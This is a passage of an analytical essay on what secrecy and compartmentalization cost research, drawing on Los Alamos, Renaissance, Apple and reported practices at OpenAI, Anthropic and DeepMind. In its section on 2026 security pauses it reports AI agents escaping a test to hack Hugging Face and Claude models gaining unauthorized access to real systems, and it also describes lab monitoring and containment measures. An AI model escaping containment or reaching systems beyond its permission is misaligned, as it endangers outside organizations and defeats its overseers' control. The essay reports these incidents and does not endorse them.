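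Secret laboratories had trouble hiring long before 1999. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme, complained in 1949 that many scientists stayed away because they expected to do only secret research they could not publish. The 1970 task force heard that laboratories were finding it harder to recruit the most brilliant people, and one member predicted that weapons research would become little better than mediocre within ten years. We can't tell from this history how many people the polygraphs and visitor rules drove away, because the laboratories already had other disadvantages as employers.

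*Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, describes a 2001 report to the laboratory's managers. That report found that employees considered the safety, security and environmental requirements excessive and an obstacle to their scientific work. Laboratory officials told GAO that this attitude caused many of the problems, because people who thought the rules unnecessary did not follow them.

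### The disks that never existed

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos staff reported that two computer disks holding classified information were missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials told GAO that employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what had happened. On July 16 the director, Peter Nanos, suspended all work except activities he considered critical.

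Thousands of employees stopped their normal work to look for the disks, which investigators later concluded did not exist. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, two employees had signed an inventory sheet listing the disks without taking an inventory. The laboratory fired both of them and said it might have solved the mystery quickly if they had taken one.

The stoppage, which officials called a stand-down, continued because managers wanted to review every activity for safety and security. They sorted 384 activities by risk. Almost all of the 341 low-risk activities, including office work and unclassified computing, had resumed by mid-August. Most of the 25 moderately hazardous ones resumed between late August and November. Most of the 18 in the highest-risk group, which included work with nuclear materials or removable classified disks, resumed between October and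 February 2005. A few critical activities continued throughout under special supervision but did not return to normal until May 2005, ten months after the stand-down began.

### How much work Los Alamos lost

The laboratory did not record how employees spent their time during the stand-down, so nobody knows exactly what it cost. GAO compared two estimates and found problems with both.

The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million. It asked managers what share of their staff's time normally went to activities at each risk level, then counted that share as lost until those activities resumed. The estimate left out most of the administrative work supporting activities that were still stopped. GAO calculated that including this work would have raised the estimate to about $155 million.

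The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, estimated that the shutdown cost at most $370 million. It treated a whole unit as stopped until its last activity resumed. If lower-risk activities made up 90% of a unit's work and resumed in November, but the rest waited until February, the agency would have counted the unit's entire payroll as lost until February.

Dividing these estimates by the laboratory's operating costs, which were about $2 billion in the 2004 fiscal year, gives an estimate of the time lost.

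| Estimate | Cost | Share of a year's operating costs | Equivalent time for the whole laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own figure | $121 million | 6% | 3 weeks |
| Laboratory's figure with support costs | $155 million | 8% | 4 weeks |
| Upper limit | $370 million | 19% | 10 weeks |

The conversion assumes that a dollar pays for the same amount of useful work in every part of the laboratory, that stopped activities produced nothing, and that other work continued at its usual speed. None of these assumptions is quite true. Scientists who could not run experiments wrote papers and cleared a backlog of simpler tasks, so some of the lost time was useful. But the estimates omit the future cost of delays and of fixing more than 3,000 less urgent problems that the reviews had found. The 8% figure is the most reasonable of the three because it includes support costs without counting months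 of work that had already resumed.

Most of the laboratory's programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, according to their managers, and its nuclear weapons programmes had changed only one major delivery date. They did this by dropping some less important tests and leaving scientists less time to analyse results. A secretive AI lab might likewise release its models on time while its researchers checked their work less thoroughly, so its release dates would be a poor measure of the secrecy's harm to research.

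The stand-down delayed other organizations too, partly by cutting them off from information. Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, finished safety studies for two weapons about three and six months late, mainly because it could not get data stored on the laboratory's removable disks. The Air Force learned that a component in satellite sensors was being recalled but could not tell the Los Alamos team building the sensors, which contributed to a four-month delay. Compartments can do similar harm when people who have useful information are not allowed to pass it on.

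Most of the 8% differs from the loss that compartments cause. Los Alamos stopped its experiments altogether, whereas compartments slow work down, and many of the reviews concerned safety rather than secrecy. An order on July 23 provides a narrower measure. It made the Department of Energy's other sites suspend classified work involving removable media until they had completed an inventory. The sites reported costs totaling $13.2 million, although they counted them differently and several reported no extra cost. This suggests that checking the disks was cheap compared with stopping a whole laboratory.

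Los Alamos also lost the time only once. Under a permanent 10% slowdown, the figure Aschenbrenner used as an illustration, a lab would lose about five weeks of work every year, which is probably more than Los Alamos lost in the entire stand-down.

### The case for the shutdown

The missing disks had never existed, but the laboratory did have security problems. Its staff could not tell whether they had lost classified information, because their inventory was unreliable. In the year to June 2004 the laboratory recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents, up from 81 in the 2002 fiscal year. Two classified hard drives had gone missing there in 2000, and Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton had reviewed that incident for the government.

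The federal manager at the site supported the decision to stop work and called the length of the stand-down reasonable. He thought the laboratory's safety practices were ten years behind those of the department's other facilities. Two senior Republicans also supported the stand-down in *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*, a press release from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but they objected to taxpayers paying for it.

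The stand-down also led to a lasting change in how the laboratory stored removable classified disks and drives. It had already cut their number from more than 80,000 in late 2003 to about 35,000. It destroyed another 15,000 and moved the rest to 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them every day. This left fewer items to lose and fewer places to guard. Scientists now had to get their disks from a library, but GAO did not estimate how much time that took.

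Security failures continued after the stand-down. In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information, which GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) called the latest in a series of high-profile incidents. The stand-down may have prevented other incidents, but it did not solve the problem officials had blamed for it, employees not following the rules. The officials had told GAO that the laboratory already had enough rules and that employees knew them. If researchers at an AI lab regard its compartments as pointless, the lab could have the same problem, and its rules could slow the researchers who follow them without stopping others from breaking them.

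## Apple, Renaissance and other companies that live by secrets

Governments paid for the secrecy at Los Alamos and around stealth aircraft, but a company has to fund its own and will lose business to faster rivals if its rules slow it down too much. Companies that are both secretive and successful might therefore be evidence that strong secrecy need not slow research much.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner made this argument about quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell. Several people had told him that they could wipe out their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. He pointed out that many AI secrets could be told just as quickly, yet the trading firms manage to keep theirs and stay ahead.

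Trading firms are fairly good evidence that security against outsiders can coexist with fast research. They are much weaker evidence that internal compartments can, because the founder of Renaissance Technologies, one of the most successful firms, said it had none. Apple did have them when it developed the iPhone. The phone was a huge success, but some of its engineers remember that the secrecy caused delays and awkward workarounds.

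### How well trading firms keep secrets

Aschenbrenner did not name the people who told him about the hour-long conversation, and they had presumably never had such a conversation themselves. A competitor might also need the firm's data and computer systems to use what it heard.

Jane Street, the firm he named as an example, has had trouble keeping its secrets. In April 2024, two months before his essays appeared, it sued two former traders and their new employer, Millennium Management, accusing them of using a secret strategy that had earned Jane Street about $1 billion in 2023. The defendants denied wrongdoing and the case settled that December, so no court decided whether they had taken anything.

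Trading firms also often pay departing staff to stay away from competitors for a year or more, by which time much of what those people know is out of date. Many AI labs lack this defence because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

### Renaissance's open researchers

In 1982, the mathematician Jim Simons founded the company that became Renaissance. By 1988 he had decided to base all its trades on mathematical models, and in 2012 it managed roughly $20 billion, according to the Simons Foundation (2012). Its main fund, Medallion, takes no outside investors. *Renaissance Technologies*, an episode of the podcast Acquired, reports that employees sign lifelong non-disclosure agreements.

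Renaissance did the opposite among its researchers. Alpha Architect (2013) quotes Simons as saying that the most important thing the firm did was to have an open atmosphere, with "no compartmentization". All the researchers met weekly to discuss new ideas, and Simons wanted people to talk about their work as early as possible. They could also reportedly read one another's code. Simons had seen a similar arrangement as a government code breaker, in a group that told outsiders nothing but shared its work openly among its own staff.

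He was describing his own firm, and he also credited its excellent scientists and good infrastructure, so we can't tell how much the openness contributed. The openness also had risks. Renaissance sued Millennium in 2003 after two of its researchers moved there, and that case settled too.

### Separate teams at multi-manager funds

Millennium, by contrast, is a multi-manager hedge fund, which divides its money among many teams that trade independently. Each team mostly keeps its methods to itself, and its pay depends heavily on its own profits. Central managers watch the total risk and take money away from teams that lose too much.

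The separation has a financial benefit unrelated to secrecy. Suppose a fund divides its money equally among 100 teams, and each team's yearly return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, meaning it is typically about that far from its average. If the teams' returns are unrelated, good and bad years mostly cancel out, and the whole fund's standard deviation is only 1 point. If the teams borrow enough of each other's ideas to give their returns a correlation of 0.1, it rises to 3.3 points. Sharing ideas might raise the teams' average profit, but it would make the fund much riskier.

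Renaissance's researchers all worked to improve one trading system. A better way to clean price data could improve trades throughout the system, so hiding it from colleagues would have wasted most of its value. A mistake could also spread through the system, which gave the researchers a reason to check each other's work.

An AI lab resembles Renaissance once it is building its main model, because the data, training recipe and code all go into that one model. One team's choice of data can make another team's recipe work better or worse. In early research, the lab is more like a multi-manager fund, because it may want a few teams to try different methods separately. Unlike the fund, which can keep its teams separate forever, the lab eventually has to combine their best ideas.

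Renaissance has only a few hundred employees, and its openness may be hard to copy in a lab with thousands. If each person who knew a secret had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 26% with 300 people and 95% with 3,000. The 0.1% is invented, and Renaissance's staff may be unusually unlikely to leave because the firm has made many of them rich. The calculation still suggests that a large lab might have to limit who knows its most valuable ideas, even if a small one could share everything with its staff.

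### Being "disclosed" at Apple

At Apple, employees may discuss a secret project only with people who are "disclosed" on it, meaning the company has told them about it. *This is how Apple keeps the secrets* (Lashinsky, 2012) describes the system based on interviews with former employees, many of them unnamed. Stanford Technology Ventures Program's *Keeping Company Secrets* (2024) mentions the "awkward kabuki dance" before a meeting, as people try to find out whether a colleague is disclosed without naming the topic. Jon Rubinstein, then Apple's senior hardware executive, told Business Week in 2000 that the company had "cells, like a terrorist organization".

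The iPhone project began in November 2004. Scott Forstall, who led the software work, described some of its rules when he testified in a 2012 patent trial. Fortune's *19 incredible Apple secrets revealed in court* (2012) reports that he told recruits he could not say what they would be working on, only that they would lose their nights and weekends. The team worked in a separate area with security cameras.

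Other details come from participants' memories. According to 9to5Mac, former engineer Terry Lambert recalled in an online post that he had to sign one non-disclosure agreement before he could see a second, which contained the project's code name. Apple also gave different groups different code names, so two teams could work on the same project without realizing it.

Apple also kept secrets within the project. Macmillan's *The Moon Mission*, an excerpt from Fred Vogelstein's book *Dogfight*, explains that engineers designing the electronics could not see the phone's software and tested their work with substitute code. Software engineers used a simulator in place of the hardware. Andy Grignon, the senior engineer for the phone's radios, recalled that Apple made a second, ugly interface with red buttons and boxes so that most of the team would never see the real one. Staff called the substitute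 interface "Skankphone", according to The Next Web (2014).

The two groups still needed each other's information. Nitin Ganatra, a software manager, remembered running from the room with the real interface to another room, where he drew its rough proportions on a whiteboard for engineers who weren't allowed to see it. Grignon sat two of his engineers side by side to fix the code, with a curtain between them because only one had full access. Both stories appear in *Apple's "Skankphone" Was the iPhone's Ugly Twin Brother*. Ganatra's drawing served the same purpose as the summary Dr. Chen gets of the training recipe, but Ganatra could go back and check if someone asked about a detail he had left out.

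Some people got around the secrecy rules. Lambert said he first learned of the project unofficially, and PhoneArena's *Ex-Apple engineer talks about working on the original iPhone* quotes him as saying that shipping the product mattered more than being too strict about secrecy. The phone therefore succeeded partly because of exceptions to the rules, as Have Blue did.

### What secrecy cost the iPhone

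The clearest reported delay came shortly before Apple unveiled the iPhone on January 9, 2007. The phone's processor and cell radio did not communicate reliably, and according to the Macmillan excerpt, finding out why took much of the previous four months. Grignon said the problem "almost brought the iPhone program to a halt". Samsung made the processor and Infineon made the radio, and Apple's secrecy had kept the two suppliers from working together. In desperation, Apple flew engineers from both companies to its headquarters to help fix the fault.

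Grignon is a named participant, but the claim in the excerpt that secrecy was to blame is Vogelstein's. Vogelstein adds that phone makers did not ordinarily have this problem. That supports his explanation, but Apple had also never built a phone before. We don't know how much sooner the engineers would have solved the problem if the suppliers had been in contact from the start.

Another late surprise involved a prototype from early 2006. Its case was made entirely of brushed aluminium, which blocks radio waves. Jobs and Jony Ive, the chief designer, were very proud of it until two engineers explained the physics. An antenna specialist would have noticed the problem in the first sketch, but few employees could enter Ive's studio. Nobody in the excerpt blames secrecy for this mistake, so it is only a guess that secrecy contributed.

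Apple may also have duplicated work. Brian Merchant's 2017 book *The One Device* describes two competing phone projects. Tony Fadell's iPod division worked on an iPod that could make calls, without knowing that a small design group was developing touchscreen software. The division built a couple of hundred of these phones, but the iPod's wheel was terrible for dialing and typing.

Much of that competition was deliberate, because Jobs wanted a safer option while engineers found out whether the touchscreen could work. David Tupman, who led the hardware work, told Merchant that the iPod phone's radio system went into the final iPhone, so not all of the effort was wasted.

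Participants also disagree about what happened. In MacRumors' *Tony Fadell Shares New Details on Prototype iPhone Software* (2017), Fadell says there were competing ideas rather than competing teams, and that everyone worked on all of them. His memory is not entirely reliable. Merchant quotes him as saying that Phil Schiller, the head of marketing, had fought for a physical keyboard. Farber's *Apple Exec Denies iPhone Story in Book* (2017) reports that Schiller denied it, and Pixel Envy's *Mixed Messages in an Excerpt From 'The One Device'* notes that Fadell then disowned the story too.

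### What Apple gained

Apple still went from approving a phone to unveiling one in a little over two years. Greg Christie, who led the interface designers, called his team "shockingly small" in an interview Apple had permitted, according to MacRumors' *Original iPhone Engineer Greg Christie Gives Details on Development Process* (2014). The team worked in one windowless room and left their best ideas on the whiteboards, so the people who most needed to talk to each other could do so freely.

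Lashinsky thought secrecy also helped employees concentrate, because they could not interfere in other people's projects and did not know enough to play office politics. Groves made the same argument about the Manhattan Project. Lashinsky had no measurements to support it, and Apple's employees may have worked hard for other reasons.

Rivals seem to have been unprepared for the iPhone. According to TechRadar's *Inside Apple*, an unnamed employee of RIM, which made the BlackBerry, said its experts had thought such a phone was impossible because it would need too much power. Apple also wanted the publicity of a surprise. Bob Borchers, a former marketing executive, remembered the head of security telling new staff that this publicity was worth millions of dollars.

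Most of these benefits depended on keeping the phone secret until its launch. Competitors could buy one as soon as it went on sale, take it apart and copy what they saw. An AI lab often wants to keep a training method secret for years after it releases the model, so it would have to keep its compartments, and accept slower research, for much longer.

### Apple's AI researchers

In 2015, critics argued that the same habits were holding back Apple's work on AI. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote about this for Bloomberg that year in *Apple's Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development*. Apple had published no AI papers at the time. AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says* relays a report that Apple employees at a leading conference named their employer only if someone asked.

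Trevor Darrell, who managed a machine-learning centre at Berkeley, told Bloomberg that top students cared most about being able to publish and stay part of the scientific community. 9to5Mac's *Apple's artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015) quotes Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto calling Apple "off the scale in terms of secrecy". Both men were outsiders, but they taught the students Apple wanted to hire, so they were well placed to judge the effect on recruitment.

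Unnamed sources said that Apple told its AI staff to lock their offices whenever they left and did not tell them what similar teams in the company were doing. The article also gave Apple Maps as an example of what can go wrong when AI teams are cut off from each other.

Apple relaxed its secrecy toward outsiders in December 2016, when Russ Salakhutdinov, its director of AI research, announced that its researchers could publish. One of their first papers shared a best-paper award at a major computer-vision conference the following year. But the ban on publishing does not seem to have been Apple's main problem, because its AI products did not catch up after the ban ended. In March 2025 Apple postponed a major upgrade to Siri, its voice assistant, and in January 2026 it announced that its next generation of models would build on Google's Gemini.

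Several other factors could explain the lag. The New York Times reported in 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Apple's finance chief had cut back a planned increase in spending on AI chips. Apple also restricts its use of customers' data to protect their privacy, and it has favoured models small enough to run on a phone. Competitors could also offer researchers more money. In 2025 Meta hired away the head of Apple's main language-model team, although he had been free to publish. Internal compartments may also have contributed, but the 2016 change cannot be used to test that, because it concerned what researchers could tell outsiders.

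### Secretive companies that failed

Renaissance and Apple are famous because they succeeded, so choosing them as examples creates survivorship bias. Suppose 100 secretive companies and 100 open ones start in the same field, and secrecy halves the chance of success from 20% to 10%. Ten secretive companies will still succeed. Someone who studies only those ten will find that secrecy and success go together, because they will miss the 90 secretive companies that failed and the 20 open ones that succeeded.

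Failed companies can be secretive too. Former employees told the journalist John Carreyrou that Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, kept its chemists and engineers from sharing information. The company's technology never worked reliably, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder of defrauding investors. The secrecy may have hidden the failure rather than caused it, but it also kept staff from seeing how badly other parts of the project were going. Apple has had failures too, including a car it reportedly worked on in secret for about ten years and gave up on in 2024 without selling one.

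A fairer comparison would start with every company founded in one field over a few years and record how each restricted information before anyone knew which would succeed. This would be difficult, because a company that failed in secret may leave no public record of its rules.

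## What AI labs are reported to do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all limit who can learn their best ideas. OpenAI has restricted access to particular projects. Anthropic's chief executive says his company tells staff about each efficiency technique only if they need to know it. DeepMind has mainly delayed publishing its researchers' work. Most of what outsiders know about these rules comes from unnamed employees who spoke to newspapers. Some of them describe frustration, but none has estimated how much time is lost.

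### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its security to protect its ideas from spies and rivals. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes the report. Under a system called "tenting", staff could see a project's code and data, and discuss the project, only if OpenAI had "read them in".

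OpenAI used tenting in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. A researcher without that clearance could sit near the o1 team every day without hearing about a method that would have helped her.

The other measures tightened physical and network security. OpenAI put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers, and blocked outside connections unless someone had explicitly approved them. These rules can slow people down, for instance when they need to download software, but they leave colleagues free to talk.

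One person told the Financial Times that the tents were very tight at first and that "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said OpenAI later told more people about the parts they needed, but not the rest.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a project involves ten secret techniques and that 50 people outside it each need one of them. With a single tent, OpenAI can either leave all 50 without help or admit them and tell each of them nine secrets they don't need. If it splits the tent into ten compartments, each person learns only the technique they need, but someone has to decide which one that is and keep those decisions up to date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce named compartments of this kind at ISL3, the first level at which they expect staff to notice the burden.

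SiliconANGLE also writes that the barriers slowed development, but gives no source or estimate of how much. The most direct evidence of a slowdown is therefore one person's remark about having everything or nothing.

The tents protected o1 only until its release. OpenAI launched it in late 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival reasoning model, R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model to imitate another model's answers. DeepSeek has not commented. If the accusation is true, DeepSeek learned from a product that any customer could use, and barriers between OpenAI's teams could not have stopped it.

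Even so, the episode seems to have led to stricter rules. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* quotes a person close to the security team who said it had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to one incident. The company also added defences against distillation, which would have been more relevant to DeepSeek's alleged copying than the tents.

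### What the tents left open

The tents evidently covered only part of OpenAI's work, because the company still kept most of its code in one shared repository. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI showed how much an intruder could reach as a result. Reuters reports that they used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, then reached some internal systems, including the repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

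A few stolen accounts gave access to code from many projects, which supports the case for internal compartments. It is harder to judge how much a thief would have gained. OpenAI says the repository does not contain the critical details of its models.

Some OpenAI staff had been warning its leaders about security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. His remark suggests that leaders expect security to slow them down, but it doesn't measure by how much. A company also has a reason to choose less security than its government would want, because it loses customers if it falls behind, while the whole country bears the harm if a foreign state steals its methods.

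### Anthropic's compute multipliers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described his company's compartments on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. Anthropic had discovered design improvements that made training more efficient, which he called "compute multipliers" because they have the same effect as owning more chips. It told people about a multiplier only if they needed to know. This left very few people able to leak all the secrets, though many could still leak one. Amodei said Anthropic had introduced these limits over the previous few months, and he encouraged other labs to do the same.

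Suppose Anthropic had five such techniques, each equivalent to having 1.3 times as much computing power, and that their effects multiplied. An employee who knew all five could give a rival the equivalent of 3.7 times as much computing power, while one who knew a single technique could give away only a 1.3-fold gain. These figures are invented, but they show why a lab would want to divide knowledge of its techniques among employees even if it could not stop every leak.

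The separation also slows research if the techniques affect one another. A researcher testing a new multiplier may get a misleading result because it clashes with one she has never heard of, and only the few people who know them all could warn her. That may have been manageable in 2023, when Amodei compared Anthropic's security with that of other companies of 150 people. A few well-informed leaders can talk to most of the researchers in a company that small, but not in one with thousands of staff. Amodei did not discuss how much the limits slow research.

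Amodei thought that larger companies needed compartments more. He said that if everyone in a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, he could guarantee that it had both a leaker and a spy. That was a slight exaggeration. At the invented 0.1% yearly risk per person used for Renaissance, the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 people would be 63% in one year and 95% over three, which is still too high for a lab that wants to keep a method secret that long.

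In the same interview, Amodei named Szilard as a Manhattan Project scientist he admired, partly because Szilard had kept the chain reaction secret. Reading about that history had inspired Amodei to show an early document on scaling up AI to only a few people. Szilard's example supports keeping ideas from outsiders more than from colleagues, since he spent much of the war complaining that compartmentalization was delaying the bomb.

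Anthropic still treated some design knowledge as exceptionally sensitive in the autumn of 2026. It agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in a few categories, including the basic designs of its models, known as model architectures, which it considered likely to leak.

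Anthropic may separate its secrets less well in its internal messages. According to Reuters, the security start-up Cathedral Systems said in late October 2026 that it had broken into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user records. If Cathedral's account is right, employees were discussing on Slack some of the information that need-to-know rules are supposed to restrict.

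### DeepMind's delayed papers

The reports about Google DeepMind mostly concern what its researchers can tell outsiders. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Financial Times story from April 2025 that said DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The story relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

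Six months of progress cuts the computing power needed for a given performance by about 40%, at the rate RAND's researchers cited. A single paper contains only a small part of that progress, but a lab that delays all its important papers keeps much more of it to itself.

Some of the delays may have had little to do with protecting methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays claims that the company held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly or that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Rivals would learn little about how to build a better model from a paper showing that a Google model does badly.

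One researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper now. A former researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, said the company now cared more about products and less about publishing results for the public good. The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that the rules would stifle innovation in AI.

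That warning was about the whole field, which loses access to DeepMind's work. DeepMind's own researchers can keep building on a paper that is waiting for release, as long as it circulates inside the lab. They lose time to reviews and miss comments from outsiders, but the delay probably slows them much less than it slows everyone else.

DeepMind's stricter publication rules could still hurt it by driving people away. In August, Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by Zeki, which found that DeepMind began to do worse in the competition for talent at about the time it tightened the rules. Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

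But at least 60% of the staff who left in the previous 12 months joined companies that also have secrecy rules. Anthropic took 25%, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. Pay, or the chance to work on a better model, may have mattered more to them than openness. If their former employer's rules did cause some of the departures, those rules may have worked against their purpose, because a researcher who joins a rival can tell it far more than a paper would have.

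### The security pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026 for security reasons, but mainly to control their models. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on July 30, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet.

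In August, OpenAI paused any work on Astra, its most advanced model, that did not meet new security requirements, and stopped some reinforcement learning. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that developing and testing more capable models internally brings greater risks, and that it wanted time to meet higher standards. A news story on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office mentions isolated test environments and monitoring of everything Astra does as an agent, including during training.

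Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, roughly as many people as the whole company employed when Amodei spoke in 2023. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also gave security and safeguard work to pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training. Product teams stopped developing new features. According to Fortune (2026), the engineers began moving in April, so the July incidents can't have been the original reason for the reassignment. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes the reassignment as temporary.

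These measures differ in how much they restrict what colleagues can learn from one another.

| Measure | Main purpose | Effect on sharing ideas inside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in Astra work and training | Time to meet higher safety and security standards | None directly |
| OpenAI's monitoring, with an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes | Catching harmful actions by models | Little, though it can interrupt experiments |
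| Anthropic's block on most outgoing internet traffic | Containing models and making theft harder | Little |
| Anthropic's cuts to standing access to systems that hold weights and customer data | Fewer people and accounts that could steal or misuse them | Some, if researchers need those systems |
| Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers | Faster security improvements | None directly |

Only the cuts to standing access resemble need-to-know rules, and they apply to weights and customer data rather than ideas. A researcher whose training run OpenAI paused could still tell anyone in the company what she had learned from it, unless the work was in a "tent", which restricts discussion to approved staff. The pauses are therefore very weak evidence of how much hiding ideas from colleagues slows research.

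The reports include more detail on the work lost when a lab builds security in a hurry. Reuters reports, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August. Assuming for illustration that they stayed for three months, OpenAI would have lost about 6% of a year's production engineering. Production engineers keep products and systems running, so the loss to research would probably have been smaller. Like the Los Alamos stand-down, it would also have been a one-time loss, while compartments slow research for as long as they last. A lab that wanted strict compartments would face both losses, because engineers would first need to split up its code and build access-control software.

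The pauses also qualify DePue's claim. Both companies were willing to give up some speed after their models had attacked real organizations and the public knew about it. The theft of an idea is much less visible, and a lab may never learn of it.

### A hidden recorder

In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, over a hidden recorder. The company's security staff had found the device in late September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports that prosecutors found dozens of recorded meetings or conversations on his computer, many of them involving possible trade secrets. The indictment charges him with intercepting conversations, not with stealing secrets.

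Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say there is no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence and portray him as an overly curious tinkerer, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. OpenAI said publicly that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

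If the allegations are true, the engineer got around a need-to-know rule that otherwise worked. Prosecutors say he recorded many meetings he had no right to attend. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* quotes them describing the room as a place where people often discussed proprietary research, strategy and dealings with governments. Dividing information among more teams would not have protected those conversations. OpenAI searched the room too late to protect the meetings he had already recorded, but the search stopped the device from recording more, and searching an empty room takes no time from research.

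### Three dismissals and the outside assessors

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They told The Wall Street Journal that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

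OpenAI suspected a leak about the design of its models. Tomek Korbak said the company told him he had spoken to a third party through unapproved channels. He also said colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Korbak has an obvious interest in the dispute, but his account suggests that when staff cannot tell what they may discuss, some will avoid even the conversations the company allows.

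OpenAI's defence also has some merit. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson said that the safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust, and that people inside the company can't collaborate without it. Renaissance combined lifelong confidentiality agreements with open discussion among its researchers. A lab that strictly enforces its outer security may likewise be able to keep fewer barriers between teams, if its staff understand the rules.

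Access lists can also stay too broad for a long time. Another of the dismissed researchers, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI told her it had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access and later opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI said it did not have a problem with the access itself. A lab with hundreds of compartments would have many more permissions to keep accurate.

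On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its safety work: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, the groups can see source code, training data and unfinished models, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo can publish information that comes only from employees if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

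Outside assessors make compartments harder to design. They may need to combine facts from training, testing and monitoring to find out whether a model behaves dangerously, and a need-to-know lab would keep those facts apart. A few outsiders could then know more about a project than most of the lab's researchers. Anthropic's exception for architectures keeps its most easily leaked secrets from METR but could also hide a risk that comes from the architecture.

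### AI assistants that can read everything

Labs now give their staff AI assistants that can search code, documents and messages. None of the historical cases had anything similar, and these tools could increase both the benefits and the drawbacks of compartments.

The Alfozan case is an early warning of the risk. Prosecutors say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI assistant, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Antena 3 reports that after ministry officials visited OpenAI on September 9, he asked for related internal context, such as Slack messages. According to Reuters, he also used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. It is unclear from the reports whether the tools showed him anything he could not have opened himself.

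An AI assistant can weaken security even if it obeys every access rule. Reuters notes that OpenAI's shared repository was so large and complicated that some would-be attackers may not have known where to look. AI agents can now search that much material. An employee with permission to open 100,000 files might read only 200 of them, but with an assistant she can ask a question about all 100,000. A lab that relied on information being hard to find would need real barriers instead.

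The danger is greater if the assistant can open files that its user can't. Someone in SUMMIT might ask it to improve her code, and it might suggest a setting from ALPINE's files, so she would learn part of the secret recipe without trying to. A lab can prevent this by limiting each search to files the user is allowed to open. This works less well if the lab has trained the assistant on its internal code, because the model's weights then contain knowledge that limiting searches can't keep out of its answers. The lab might need a separate model for each compartment.

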